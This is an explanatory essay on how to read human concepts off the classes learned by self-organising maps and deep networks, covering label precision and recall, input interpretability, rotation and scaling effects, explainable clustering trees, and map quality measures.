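# Interpreting What Layered Perception Models Learn as Human Concepts

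## What a layered perception model learns, and what counts as reading a concept

A layered perception model is a computer program that takes in raw measurements, such as the brightness of pixels or the loudness of a sound at different pitches, and sorts them in stages. The first layer groups similar inputs into classes. The next layer groups similar patterns of those classes into further classes, and so on. In many such models, nobody tells the program what the classes should be or what any of them means. Deep neural networks, which now do most machine vision and language processing, have this layered form. So do stacks of self-organising maps, an older and simpler kind of network. *Perception, Imagery, Memory and Consciousness* presents a cognitive architecture whose perceptual parts rely largely on such maps.

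A trained model contains only numbers. To say what one of its classes stands for, a person has to choose a word for it, and that word can be wrong in more than one way. The self-organising map is a good place to start because a reader can follow every step of its learning by hand.

### The self-organising map

Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map around 1981–82, as he recounts in *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013). Earlier models of the brain's sensory maps had produced order only in small patches, and he wanted order across the whole map. The first application was speech recognition. The method is still widely used for data analysis, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025).

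The map is a grid, usually two-dimensional, of a few dozen to a few hundred units. Each unit has a prototype, which is a list of numbers (a vector) of the same length as an input. Training changes the prototypes but not the units' positions on the grid. There are therefore two kinds of distance, one between a prototype and an input and the other between two units on the grid.

Training repeats one step many times. The program takes an input x and compares it with every prototype. The unit whose prototype lies closest, usually by ordinary straight-line distance, is the winning unit. The program then moves the prototypes of the winning unit and its neighbours towards the input by the rule

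w ← w + α·h·(x − w)

Here w is a unit's prototype and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. As defined in *Kohonen network* (Kohonen and Honkela, 2007), the neighbourhood function h equals 1 at the winning unit and falls with grid distance from that unit.

In an example with an input of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.5, one unit has its prototype at (0.2, 0.6), at a distance of 1 from the input. Its neighbour on the grid has a prototype at (0.2, 0.8), at a distance of about 1.13. If no other unit is closer, the first unit wins. The input minus its prototype is (0.8, −0.6), so the prototype moves by half of that, (0.4, −0.3), to (0.6, 0.3). For the neighbour, the difference is (0.8, −0.8). If its h is 0.5, its prototype moves by a quarter of that difference (0.5 × 0.5), or (0.2, −0.2), to (0.4, 0.6). Units far away on the grid have an h near zero, so their prototypes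 hardly move.

The two prototypes in this example end up 0.36 apart, having started 0.2 apart, so a single step need not bring neighbours together. But if the neighbour had not moved, the gap would have grown to 0.64. Over thousands of inputs, moving neighbours along with the winning unit keeps their prototypes similar, which gives the map its order. Kohonen and Honkela point out that if only the winning unit moves, the method no longer orders the prototypes and reduces to classical vector quantisation, which finds groups but does not arrange them.

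α and h change during training. A common choice for h is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance on the grid and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The h of 0.5 above is for a neighbour one grid space away, with a σ of about 0.85. Kohonen advises starting with a σ of about half the diameter of the grid and shrinking it over roughly a thousand training steps, during which the coarse order forms. The fine adjustment then takes about ten times as many steps. He warns against letting σ fall to zero, and suggests keeping it above half the spacing of the grid.

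That advice matters when reading a prototype. A prototype is roughly the average of the inputs its unit wins, but inputs won by neighbouring units always contribute too. Their contribution is easy to calculate in the batch version of the algorithm, which Kohonen recommends over the stepwise rule for practical work, because it sets each prototype to a weighted average over the neighbourhood. Suppose a unit wins 10 inputs that average 0.2 on some measurement, and its only neighbour wins 30 inputs that average 0.6. With σ at half the grid spacing, each of the neighbour's inputs has a weight of about 0.14. The prototype settles near 0.32, well above the 0.2 average of the unit's own inputs.

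The map also depends on the random starting values and the order of the data, so whatever a unit stands for on one map may appear in a different place on another. Kohonen and Honkela suggest trying several dozen maps and keeping the one whose prototypes are closest on average to the inputs.

### Stacking one layer on another

A second layer works by the same rule as the first, but its inputs are the first layer's outputs rather than the raw data.

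A first map might have 10 by 10 units and be trained on small pieces of photographs. To describe a whole photograph, the program runs this map on the left half and then on the right half, recording the position of the winning unit each time. If the left half gives row 2, column 7 and the right half gives row 9, column 3, the second map receives the input (2, 7, 9, 3). The second map then finds its own winning unit and moves its prototypes. After training, one of its units may have the prototype (2.4, 7.1, 8.8, 3.0), and that unit's class consists of photographs with a certain kind of left half and a certain kind of right half.

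The four numbers in that prototype are positions on the first map, not brightnesses or colours, so a person has to look up what lies there to interpret the prototype. Neighbouring units on the map stand for similar groups, so a position such as row 2.4 still makes sense even though no unit sits between rows 2 and 3. If the first layer had numbered its groups at random, an average of two group numbers would be meaningless.

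Designers can also pass on every unit's activity instead of the winner's position, or collect the winners over time so that an upper class represents a sequence. In each case, an upper layer (any layer that takes its inputs from earlier layers) can be no easier to read than the layers below it. A naming error in a lower layer carries over into every name that builds on it.

Deep networks stack layers in the same way, but their units do not compete for each input. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training usually adjusts all the weights together to reduce an error at the output. Many units can be active at once, which changes what a person can read from any one of them.

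### One unit per class, or a code spread over many

The standard terms, local and distributed representation, come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation uses one unit for each entity, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in representing many entities. The output of a self-organising map is a local code if one takes only the winning unit. *Integration of Neuromorphic AI in Event-Driven Distributed Digitized Systems* (2022) gives the extreme case of a local code, a single "cat neuron" that signals a cat in the sense data, and describes distributed codes as the default in neural networks.

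Olah (2023), in an informal note also titled *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the difference with Thorpe's example of coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, which a network could represent in several ways.

| Code | Units needed | What one active unit tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | The whole object, for instance "red circle" |
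| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | One property, for instance "red" |
| Every object a different on-off pattern | 4 | Very little without the other three |

The eight-unit code is already distributed, because it represents a red circle with two active units, but it is still readable. Olah calls this composition and considers it very helpful for interpretation, because a person can learn the parts and then read any combination. The four-unit code is harder to interpret because each unit takes part in many unrelated objects and has no sensible name. Olah calls this sharing superposition.

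He also describes a mixed code in which no single unit means "green", but two particular units active together do. The concept is then represented by a direction in the layer's activity, which is a fixed combination of units, and a person who inspects the units one at a time will miss it. Researchers therefore use the word "feature" for either a unit or a direction that they treat as a single thing the network represents, though they use it loosely. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* applies the word to a property of the input itself, such as a curve in one part of an image, and acknowledges that the idea is fuzzy.

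Distributed codes have an advantage over local ones because they help a network generalise between similar concepts. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, its predictions about gorillas change automatically. If each animal has its own unit, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit's, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalising. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off in current language models, between local codes that can be inspected directly and distributed codes that help generalisation.

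The local code gives a reader what Hinton and colleagues call a "handle", one unit that can be named. They warn that someone who has built a network by hand, with one concept per unit, will easily believe that they understand it, but that this understanding can be illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

It is also hard in practice to show that a unit responds to only one thing, a problem researchers first met in the brain. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) considers cells that seem to respond to one particular person. If the coding is distributed, an experimenter must measure several or many cells to tell whether that person is in the picture. Truly local coding would be hard to prove because each cell responds to so few pictures that the test would need pictures covering a large fraction of everything the subject knows. Any unit, biological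 or artificial, that has responded to only one thing so far may also respond to things nobody has yet shown it.

### Class, label and concept

A unit's response to dogs is not enough to show that the model has the concept of a dog, though it is easy to infer one from the other. Three different things are involved, and most of the difficulties in reading a model come from confusing them.

A class is the set of inputs that a unit, or a group of units, responds to. It is a fact about the trained model. On a self-organising map, a unit's class contains every input that is closer to that unit's prototype than to any other unit's, so each input belongs to exactly one class (ties aside). In a deep network, units respond to different degrees, so a person has to choose a threshold to define a class, and one input can belong to many classes.

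A label is a word or description that a person attaches to a class, and attaching it doesn't change the model. On a self-organising map, the usual practice, as Kohonen describes it, is to label each unit with the majority category among the known categories of the inputs it wins. A unit that wins 51 dogs and 49 foxes is labelled "dog", which is correct by this rule but would mislead almost anyone who relied on it.

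A concept is a way of sorting things that a person can recognise, apply to new cases and use in reasoning. The forum post *inherently interpretable architectures* treats concepts as abstractions, what remains of sensory data after unnecessary detail is removed. It also distinguishes knowledge from understanding, using a story from the philosophical literature in which a father tells his son that faulty wiring burned the house down. The son now knows the cause but does not understand how faulty wiring could start a fire. Similarly, someone who has read "unit 14: fur" off a list can repeat the label but cannot say whether unit 14 will win for a fur coat, a thistle or a shaved dog.

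A model's units and classes may not match human concepts one to one. A person's concept of a dog may be spread over thirty units of a map, none of which covers all dogs. Two units may deserve the same label, and some classes may be regular and useful to the model even though no human word fits them.

### How well a label fits: precision and recall

Two fractions measure how well a label matches the class of inputs that activate a unit. Precision is the share of those inputs to which the label applies. It is low when many of the inputs that activate the unit fall outside the label. Recall is the share of all inputs to which the label applies that activate the unit. It is low when the unit fails to respond to many of them.

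Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. The label "physical object" will have precision near 1 and recall near zero for almost any unit in a vision model. Both also depend on the test inputs, since a unit may score perfectly on a collection that contains none of the cases where it would fail.

Not all papers define precision and recall this way. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat a label as a prediction of when a neuron will activate. They therefore define precision as the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, so their precision is our recall and their recall is our precision. Anyone who compares figures across papers needs to check which definitions each paper uses.

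### Three standards for a reading

People claim to have "read" a unit after anything from looking at a handful of pictures to changing the unit's value and observing the effect. Three standards cover most of this range, each harder to meet than the one before.

The weakest evidence for a concept label is that it fits the clearest examples. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, or on a self-organising map the inputs closest to the unit's prototype, and look for what they share. This is quick, and researchers often first think of a label this way.

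A stricter standard, in the terms Huang and colleagues use, is that the unit should activate on all and only the inputs that the label picks out. Precision and recall must then both be close to 1, including on borderline cases.

An invented case shows how a label can meet the weaker standard but fail the stricter one. A self-organising map learns from 1,000 pictures of vehicles, each described by its colours and proportions. One unit best matches 100 of them. A person looks at the 20 pictures closest to the unit's prototype, sees that they all show fire engines, and labels the unit "fire engine". But only 40 of the unit's 100 pictures show fire engines, and the other 60 show red buses and red lorries. The collection has 50 fire engines, and the other ten are yellow and match another unit better. The label's precision is therefore 40/100, or 0.4, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.8. "Large red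 vehicle" would have been a far better label, but nothing in the 20 closest pictures suggested that the unit also covered buses and lorries.

In that case the label was mainly too narrow. A label can also be too broad, and Huang and colleagues show how easily this goes unnoticed. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and someone labels it "year 2000 and 2001". The label will almost certainly pass a check on the neuron's five strongest examples and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about half a per cent. Testing the neuron on texts chosen because they contain "2001" would expose the error.

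The boundary standard assumes that the label has a boundary, but many words lack a sharp one. Huang and colleagues note that English speakers disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end years, so explanations often need further explanation. Anyone testing a label has to settle such questions first, and part of any mismatch may come from the word rather than the unit.

The most demanding standard is that the label predicts what the rest of the model does with the class. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. To tell them apart, they record a neuron's value on one input and substitute it while the model processes another. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it takes for a different year should change the model's answer to match.

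Suppose a second map takes the vehicle map's outputs and sorts whole street scenes, and one of its classes is made up largely of emergencies. The second map receives the same signal for a red bus as for a fire engine, so it may well put a scene with a red bus outside a smoking building among the emergencies. Anyone who trusts the label "fire engine" will expect the scene to fall in some other class, so an error at the boundary in the lower layer becomes a wrong prediction about the upper one.

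A label with the right boundary can still fail this standard. Suppose "large red vehicle" matches the lower unit's class exactly, but every prototype in the second map has the same value for that unit's output. The output then adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it can never change which upper unit wins, and the label doesn't help a person predict what the second map will do. This test doesn't apply to a single map with nothing above it, so a reading of such a map can at best get the boundary right.

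## How the choice of inputs decides what can be read

The prototypes of a self-organising map have the same form as its inputs, so a person who cannot understand the inputs cannot directly understand the prototypes. Input interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's inputs, value by value or as a whole. A person can judge it before training by looking at a few inputs.

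### Named values, recognisable wholes, and neither

In a table of attributes, every value has a name. A row might give an animal's weight, its number of legs and whether it has feathers, and a reader can understand each value on its own.

The individual values in an image have no useful names. "Brightness at row 40, column 12" is accurate, but that pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. A person can, however, display the whole image and recognise what it shows. Similarly, a person can understand recorded speech by playing it, but not by reading its values as numbers. A person can also display the prototypes of a map trained on images, although these tend to be blurred because they are averages.

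Other inputs offer neither kind of help. A principal component is a weighted sum of all the original measurements, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that another network has computed to represent a word or a picture. A person can plot either but will recognise nothing in the plot, and the same is true of signals from an unfamiliar sensor.

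How readable an input is depends partly on the reader. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery. The clinicians often found a patient's original pulse signal more useful than its mean, though most other people would not know how to interpret the signal.

Researchers disagree about whether text is easier than images to parse into concepts, but one common way of preparing it produces named values. Kohonen describes maps whose inputs are word counts, with one column per word and weights that reduce the influence of words found in most documents.

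Kohonen warns that raw pixels will usually not work as inputs to a map, because changes in position, size and lighting affect them more than the differences between objects do. Suppose a 10 by 10 image is black except for a white vertical line one pixel wide. Moving the line one column to the right switches twenty pixels between 0 and 1, so the distance between the two images is √20, or about 4.5. The distance from the original to a completely black image is only √10, or about 3.2, so by this measure the original is closer to an image with no line than to one with the same line moved by one pixel.

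Kohonen's remedy is to replace the pixels with quantities that change less, such as colour spectra, wavelets or principal components. This may produce better classes, but the prototypes are then lists of wavelet or component values, which a person has to convert back into a picture before recognising anything. Some quantities cannot be converted back, such as the amounts of red, green and blue in an image, because they do not determine where the colours were.

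### A map of animals

Ritter and Kohonen's 1989 map of animals is a standard example of a map with named inputs. They described sixteen animals by thirteen yes-or-no attributes: three for size (small, medium, big), six for body (two legs, four legs, hair, hooves, mane, feathers) and four for what the animal likes to do (hunt, run, fly, swim). Each input also contained a code for the animal's name. The name codes were all equally far apart, so they held no information about which animals were alike. Ritter and Kohonen scaled them down so that the attributes dominated.

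The map had 10 by 10 units. After training, Ritter and Kohonen presented each name code without the attributes and noted which unit responded most strongly. The birds occupied one region of the grid, hunting mammals such as the lion and the tiger another, and grazers such as the horse and the cow a third, although nobody had given the program these groups.

A person can read the attribute part of any prototype on this map as a list. Each attribute is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a prototype's value for an attribute shows what weighted share of the inputs that shaped the prototype had that attribute. A value of 0.9 for "feathers" means that about nine-tenths of those inputs, by weight, had feathers. Someone could pick out the high values among the thirteen and write "feathered, two legs, flies" without seeing an animal. Labelling algorithms automate much the same step.

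The choice of attributes also influenced which groups emerged. Every bird in the table differs from every mammal on four attributes (two legs, four legs, hair and feathers), which adds 4 to the squared distance between them, while a difference in hunting adds only 1. The table therefore made a division between birds and mammals very likely before training began. It also has no column for stripes, so the horse and the zebra have identical attributes and cannot be separated without their name codes.

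When a model's inputs are named properties, a person can describe what it learns using those names, but they may not be the words the person wanted. In *The Emergence of Semantic Topography in a Neurally-Inspired Computational Model*, Newman and Polk (2007) described 96 objects of eight kinds, including dogs, tables and trees, by ten named values such as hue, height and roundness. They trained separate maps on colour, size, shape and surface. On the size map, larger objects lay towards the top and taller ones towards the left, but only the cats and the bicycles had regions to themselves. A reader could therefore describe a unit on that map as "large and tall" but could rarely match it to a single kind of object, such as a table.

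### The same classes without the names

In these examples, the names come from the table's headings, and training never uses them. Rotating the data shows how little the classes depend on the names.

Suppose two units have the prototypes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on "feathers" and "hooves", so the first stands for feathered animals and the second for hoofed ones. If we rotate the plane by 45° anticlockwise, the new first value is (feathers − hooves)/√2 and the new second value is (feathers + hooves)/√2, so the prototypes become (0.57, 0.71) and (−0.57, 0.71). They are still 1.13 apart, because rotation preserves distances, but their values are no longer amounts of feathers or hooves.

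The same holds for a whole training run. Imagine two maps, one trained on the original data and the other on the rotated data, with the second map's starting prototypes rotated in the same way and the inputs in the same order. At the first step all the distances agree, so the same unit wins on both maps. Writing R for the rotation, the second map then moves each prototype by the usual rule:

Rw + α·h·(Rx − Rw) = R(w + α·h·(x − w))

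The right-hand side is the first map's new prototype, rotated. The learning rate α is the same for both maps, and so is the neighbourhood function h, because it depends on the grid, which is not rotated. The second map is therefore still an exact rotated copy of the first after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. Each unit ends up with the same class on both maps.

The earlier example of a training step can serve as a check. In that example, a prototype moved halfway towards the input (1, 0), from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.3). After a 45° rotation, the input is (0.71, 0.71) and the prototype starts at (−0.28, 0.57). Moving it halfway gives (0.21, 0.64), which is the same as rotating (0.6, 0.3) by 45°.

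Kohonen's recommended way of choosing the starting prototypes meets the requirement that they rotate with the data, except that the map may come out as a mirror image. He recommends spacing them regularly along the two directions in which the data vary most, and those directions turn with the data. If the starting values are instead drawn at random from a fixed range, the rotated data will generally produce a different map, just as two random starts on the original data would.

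*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for neural networks that learn from labelled examples. A learning algorithm is rotation invariant if rotating the training inputs and the test input together does not change its predictions. The paper shows that any network trained by gradient descent has this property if its first layer connects every unit to every input and its random starting weights favour no direction. The weights rotate with the inputs, so the first layer's weighted sums do not change.

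The rotation argument proves that two maps can have identical classes even though a person can read the prototypes of only one. Every label has the same precision and recall on both maps, and the average distance from inputs to their prototypes is also the same. No score based on distances or classes can therefore show whether a person can read a map's prototypes. That depends on whether the person knows what the values refer to.

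The rotated values can still be described in two dimensions, where they are a difference and a sum. Someone who knew this could read 0.57 as "more feathers than hooves". But a rotation of all thirteen animal attributes could mix every attribute into every value, and hardly anyone could keep track of thirteen such mixtures.

A rotation-invariant algorithm (*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, 2026) treats all directions in the data equally, so it cannot favour those that correspond to named inputs. Warmuth and colleagues calculate how much error this causes in networks. If the right answer depends on only one of d inputs, then for certain sets of d examples, a rotation-invariant algorithm that has seen k of them has an error of at least 1 − k/d over the whole set. With 100 inputs and 25 examples, the error is at least 0.75. This bound does not apply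 to self-organising maps, which have no right answers to learn, but their training rule also gives no preference to the named directions. If a map's classes line up with single attributes, the reason lies in the data or in how someone chose and scaled the columns.

### Recovering the names

Someone who knows the rotation can reverse it. Turning (0.57, 0.71) back by 45° gives (0.9, 0.1), apart from rounding, and the prototype again describes a feathered animal. Converting to principal components is also a rotation (after subtracting the mean) if all of them are kept, so knowing the weights is enough to translate every prototype exactly. People usually keep only the largest components, and the translation then gives the original attributes only approximately, because the information in the discarded components is lost.

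Stored examples can also be used to recover a prototype in terms of the original, named features. Rotation does not change which animals each unit wins, so anyone who has kept the original records can look up those animals and average their original values. The result is roughly the named prototype, but it leaves out the contribution of neighbouring units unless their inputs are included with the right weights. This method does not require knowing how the data were transformed, so it also works for embeddings, whose computation may be far too complicated to undo. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses explanation by example as a general method, in which one finds the cases that a trained model's internal values place closest to a new case, much as doctors refer to case studies to support a treatment.

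Even a few examples may reveal the rotation. If someone remembers that one animal had the values (1, 0) and finds it in the rotated data at (0.71, 0.71), the angle must be 45°, assuming nobody also reflected the data. More attributes require more examples. Privacy researchers also study this problem, because data owners can rotate a table to hide its values while keeping it useful for analysis. *Classification and Evaluation the Privacy Preserving Data Mining Techniques* (2011) notes that rotation preserves distances but that attackers with prior knowledge may defeat it. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (2009) is about such attacks.

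Random codes show especially clearly why it is useful to keep a record. In one method that Kohonen describes, each word receives a random list of numbers, and the map learns from short sequences of these codes. The individual numbers mean nothing, but anyone with the table of words and codes can look up which word a code stands for. Without that table, the original text or any other link to the words, a reader could not tell what the map's classes contain, even if the classes were perfectly regular.

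### Rescaling an input changes the classes

Stretching one input, for example by changing its unit of measurement, changes the distances between data points and therefore the classes. It may seem a smaller change than rotating all the inputs because each input keeps its name.

Suppose a map uses two inputs, feathers (1 or 0) and body length in metres. One unit has the prototype (1, 0.4), for small feathered animals, and another has (0, 1.2), for wolf-sized animals without feathers. A swan 1.2 metres long has the values (1, 1.2). Its distance is 0.8 from the first prototype and 1.0 from the second, so the map groups it with the birds. If length is in centimetres, the prototypes are (1, 40) and (0, 120) and the swan is (1, 120). Its distance is then 80 from the first and 1 from the second, so the map groups it with the wolves. During training, the swan would also pull a different prototype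 towards it, and the two maps would differ more with each such step. Only multiplying all the inputs and starting prototypes by the same number leaves the classes unchanged.

Kohonen and Honkela call scaling "a very subtle problem" and say that no simple rule determines the best choice when the inputs measure different kinds of things. They often find it useful to give all inputs the same variance, but this is also a choice about how much each input should count. If one animal in a hundred has a certain attribute and half have another, giving both attributes a variance of 1 puts "yes" and "no" about 10 apart on the rare attribute and 2 apart on the common one. The rare attribute then has five times the effect on distance, which may be appropriate for a rare symptom in a medical table but wrong for a rare typing error.

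Someone reading a prototype therefore needs to know how the features were scaled as well as their names. In the centimetre version of the map, every prototype still lists feathers by name with a sensible value, but feathers hardly ever affect which unit wins. If someone labels a unit "feathered" because its value for feathers is high, the label describes a property that many of the unit's inputs share, but the map barely uses that property to sort them.

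### What makes an input interpretable

Lipton defines decomposability as the property that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. He writes that this requires the inputs themselves to be "individually interpretable", which rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats the condition and adds that people should be able to understand each part without further tools. Researchers still use decomposability to classify models, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does.

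Each column in a table of named attributes can have a meaning that a person understands, but rotating the data mixes the attributes and removes those meanings. Lipton treats raw or lightly processed inputs as an advantage of deep networks because they are at least intuitively meaningful. With images, a person understands what a pixel measures but learns almost nothing from one pixel, so it is more useful to ask whether a person can recognise the whole input than whether each number has an explanation.

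Lipton also warns against trusting decomposability blindly, because an input's apparent role can depend on which other inputs the model has. In his example, a linear model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The animal map has a similar weakness. Removing "hair" and "four legs" from the table would reduce the distance between birds and mammals and might change what a unit's position means.

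"Individually interpretable" does not specify what a person must understand about an input. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition. (They use "feature" to mean a column of a table, which is called an input here.) They propose a more detailed list of properties, based on their experience in five fields, including child welfare and cybersecurity. They illustrate the list with an imaginary model that predicts the top speed of cars.

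| Property | What it requires | An input that has it | An input that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know what the words or codes refer to | "Colour is blue" | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is the most natural one for the users | "Colour" | "Colour is blue", true or false |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity that users can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
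| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it relates to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea that users have a word for | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |

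"Yearly miles travelled" fails the last requirement because it could be a total, a mean or a trend. Three further properties concern an input's use in the model: whether it helps prediction, whether the model can accept it, and whether it is in its final form for training. The input x12 has all three, so developers may be content with inputs that nobody else can read.

The list covers tables, and Zytek and colleagues say that images and text need a separate discussion. The "meaningful" property also fits self-organising maps poorly, because it relates an input to an outcome that the model predicts, and an ordinary map does not predict anything. The other properties apply directly, and trackability describes what a person needs in order to use stored examples.

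Much of the practical advice from Zytek and colleagues is to undo, for the reader, the changes made to the data for the model. For a map, this means converting a normalised length of 0.8 back into metres before showing a prototype. They also advise marking values that were filled in for missing ones. Satellite operators asked for this, and it matters for a prototype too, since the average may otherwise describe a measurement that hardly any of the inputs contained.

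### When every input is readable and the class is not

Zytek and colleagues write that models "are only as interpretable as their features". This makes readable inputs necessary, but their own child-welfare study suggests that they may not be enough. The model predicted risk from more than 400 inputs, all chosen by people and worded in ordinary language, yet most of the screeners' confusion still came from the inputs. One screener could not see why missing dates of birth for two parents should lower a child's risk, even though the wording was clear.

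On a map, the trouble can come from the way a class combines its inputs. Suppose two units sort animals by three yes-or-no attributes, in the order feathers, swims, hunts. Unit A has the prototype (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) and unit B has (0.4, 0.6, 0.7). Comparing the two squared distances shows that A wins whenever

0.4 × feathers − 0.2 × swims − 0.6 × hunts > −0.24

Trying all eight combinations shows that class A includes every animal that doesn't hunt, along with feathered hunters that don't swim. Class B includes the rest. The eagle is therefore in the same class as the cow, while the penguin, a feathered hunter that swims, is in the same class as the lion.

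Every input here and every number in the prototypes has a plain name, but it is hard to guess from (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) that the class includes cows and excludes penguins. One reason is that an average doesn't show which features occur together. Averages of 0.5 for "swims" and 0.4 for "hunts" could come from a class with many swimming hunters or with none. Another reason is that A's class also depends on B's prototype, so moving B would change which animals A's class includes.

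*Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) points out that, in similar methods, assigning an input to a cluster requires its distance to every centre, and each distance depends on all the input's values. The example above has only two units and three attributes. On the animal map, a unit's class is the set of inputs that satisfy 99 such inequalities, one for each other unit. Each inequality involves thirteen attributes plus the name code. Many of the inequalities will make no difference in practice, but a person has to find out which.

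A simpler rule can often replace such a class. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) describes clusters by a tree of questions, each comparing a single attribute with a threshold. (K-means clustering is a self-organising map in which only the winning unit learns.) A person can see why an input belongs to a cluster by following its answers down the tree. For units A and B, a tree with one question, "Does it hunt?", classifies every input correctly except the feathered hunters that don't swim. A tree with further questions about feathers and then swimming reproduces both classes exactly, using four end points for the two classes.

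Tests on real data suggest that trees of about this size are often large enough. *ExKMC* (2020) compared trees having two to four times as many end points as clusters with standard k-means on eleven datasets, measuring the total squared distance from the inputs to their cluster centres. The trees' totals were within 1–2% of the standard method's on every dataset except CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the paper conjectures that single pixels are not sufficient to describe the clusters. However, a small difference in total distance doesn't guarantee the same groupings. An input halfway between two centres adds almost the same amount whichever cluster it joins, so a tree can misplace many borderline inputs with little effect on the total, and these are the inputs whose labels most need checking.

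The tree can also become too long to follow. With one end point per cluster, some data require a chain of questions one shorter than the number of clusters, so 100 clusters can require 99 questions in a row. Lipton argues more generally that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even if each line is readable. Even a short rule can fail to express a concept. Anyone can use "does not hunt, or has feathers and hunts but does not swim" to classify a new animal correctly, but it is hard to think of anything else a person could conclude about the animal from it.

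## Labelling the classes of a single self-organising map

A trained map is a grid of units, each with a prototype but no name. To name its classes, an analyst first checks that the map fits the data, then looks at how the inputs vary across the grid, groups similar units, and finally names the groups. The check comes first because the later steps assume that neighbouring units are alike, which may not be true on a badly trained map.

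### Checking the map

Two numbers are standard for this check. The quantisation error (QE) is the average distance between an input and the prototype of its winning unit. For N inputs,

QE = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − w_b(i)‖

where b(i) is the winning unit for the input xᵢ. The topographic error (TE) concerns the order of the map:

TE = (number of inputs whose two closest units are not neighbours on the grid) / N

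A topographic error (TE) of 0.3 means that, for three in ten inputs, the two closest prototypes belong to units that are not adjacent on the grid. The map is then probably folded somewhere, and a unit's neighbours are a poor guide to what it represents.

Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*, reproduce an example in which QE and TE are each misleading when used alone. The data fill a flat rectangular stripe, and the map is a single chain of units. A chain that winds close to every input has a low QE but a high TE. One that runs straight along the stripe has a low TE but leaves many inputs far from any prototype. For each input, a third measure, the combined error, adds the distance to its winning unit and the length of the shortest route from there, through neighbouring units, to its second-closest unit. This error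 is lowest for a chain between the two extremes.

QE values from different papers may not be comparable. *Self-Organizing Maps for Exploration of Partially Observed Data* (2022) defines QE with squared distances. If two inputs lie 0.5 and 1.5 from their prototypes, the formula above gives 1.0 and the squared version gives 1.25. QE also falls as units are added, because the inputs spread more finely over them. According to *Application of Visual Clustering Properties of Self Organizing Map* (2012), a low value can be a sign of overfitting.

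Forest and colleagues give the distortion, a squared error weighted by the neighbourhood function, as a quantity that training minimises and that could therefore serve as a single score. Baum (2007), in *Visualisations for Comparing Self-organising Maps*, adds that this holds only locally, for a finite set of inputs and a neighbourhood of fixed width, whereas the neighbourhood normally shrinks during training. Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions*, point out that the standard rules do not in general follow the slope of any single smooth function, because the winning unit changes abruptly at the border between two classes. They therefore judge maps by QE, trustworthiness (how far neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data) and continuity (how far neighbours in the data remain neighbours on the map).

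### Looking at the inputs across the grid

A self-organising map has one component plane for each input variable. Each plane is a picture of the grid in which a unit's colour shows its prototype's value for that variable. In *LabelSOM*, Rauber trained a 6 by 6 map on the table of animal attributes, leaving out the name codes. Birds filled the upper half and mammals the lower half, with hunters mostly on the left. On such a map, the plane for "feathers" is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, while the plane for "hunts" is brighter on the left. A reader who compares the two planes can see that both birds and mammals include hunters and non-hunters.

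A reader can compare thirteen planes but is unlikely to compare 482, the number of word weights Rauber's second map used from the abstracts of scientific papers. Planes also need named variables. For a map trained on another neural network's activity, they would show only where some unnamed variable is high.

The U-matrix replaces all the planes with one picture, which shows how far each prototype is from those of the neighbouring units. If four units in a row have prototypes 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 on a single variable, the distances between neighbours are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so a border runs between the second unit and the third. Baum shows a 10 by 10 map of artificial data drawn from three well-separated groups. Its U-matrix, which shows large distances in dark colours, has a dark Y-shaped band that divides three light areas. On a folded map, the U-matrix can show a border caused by the fold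 rather than the data, which is one reason to check TE first.

A U-matrix shows where a border lies but not how its two sides differ. To learn that, a reader has to go back to the component planes and find the variables whose values change sharply at the border.

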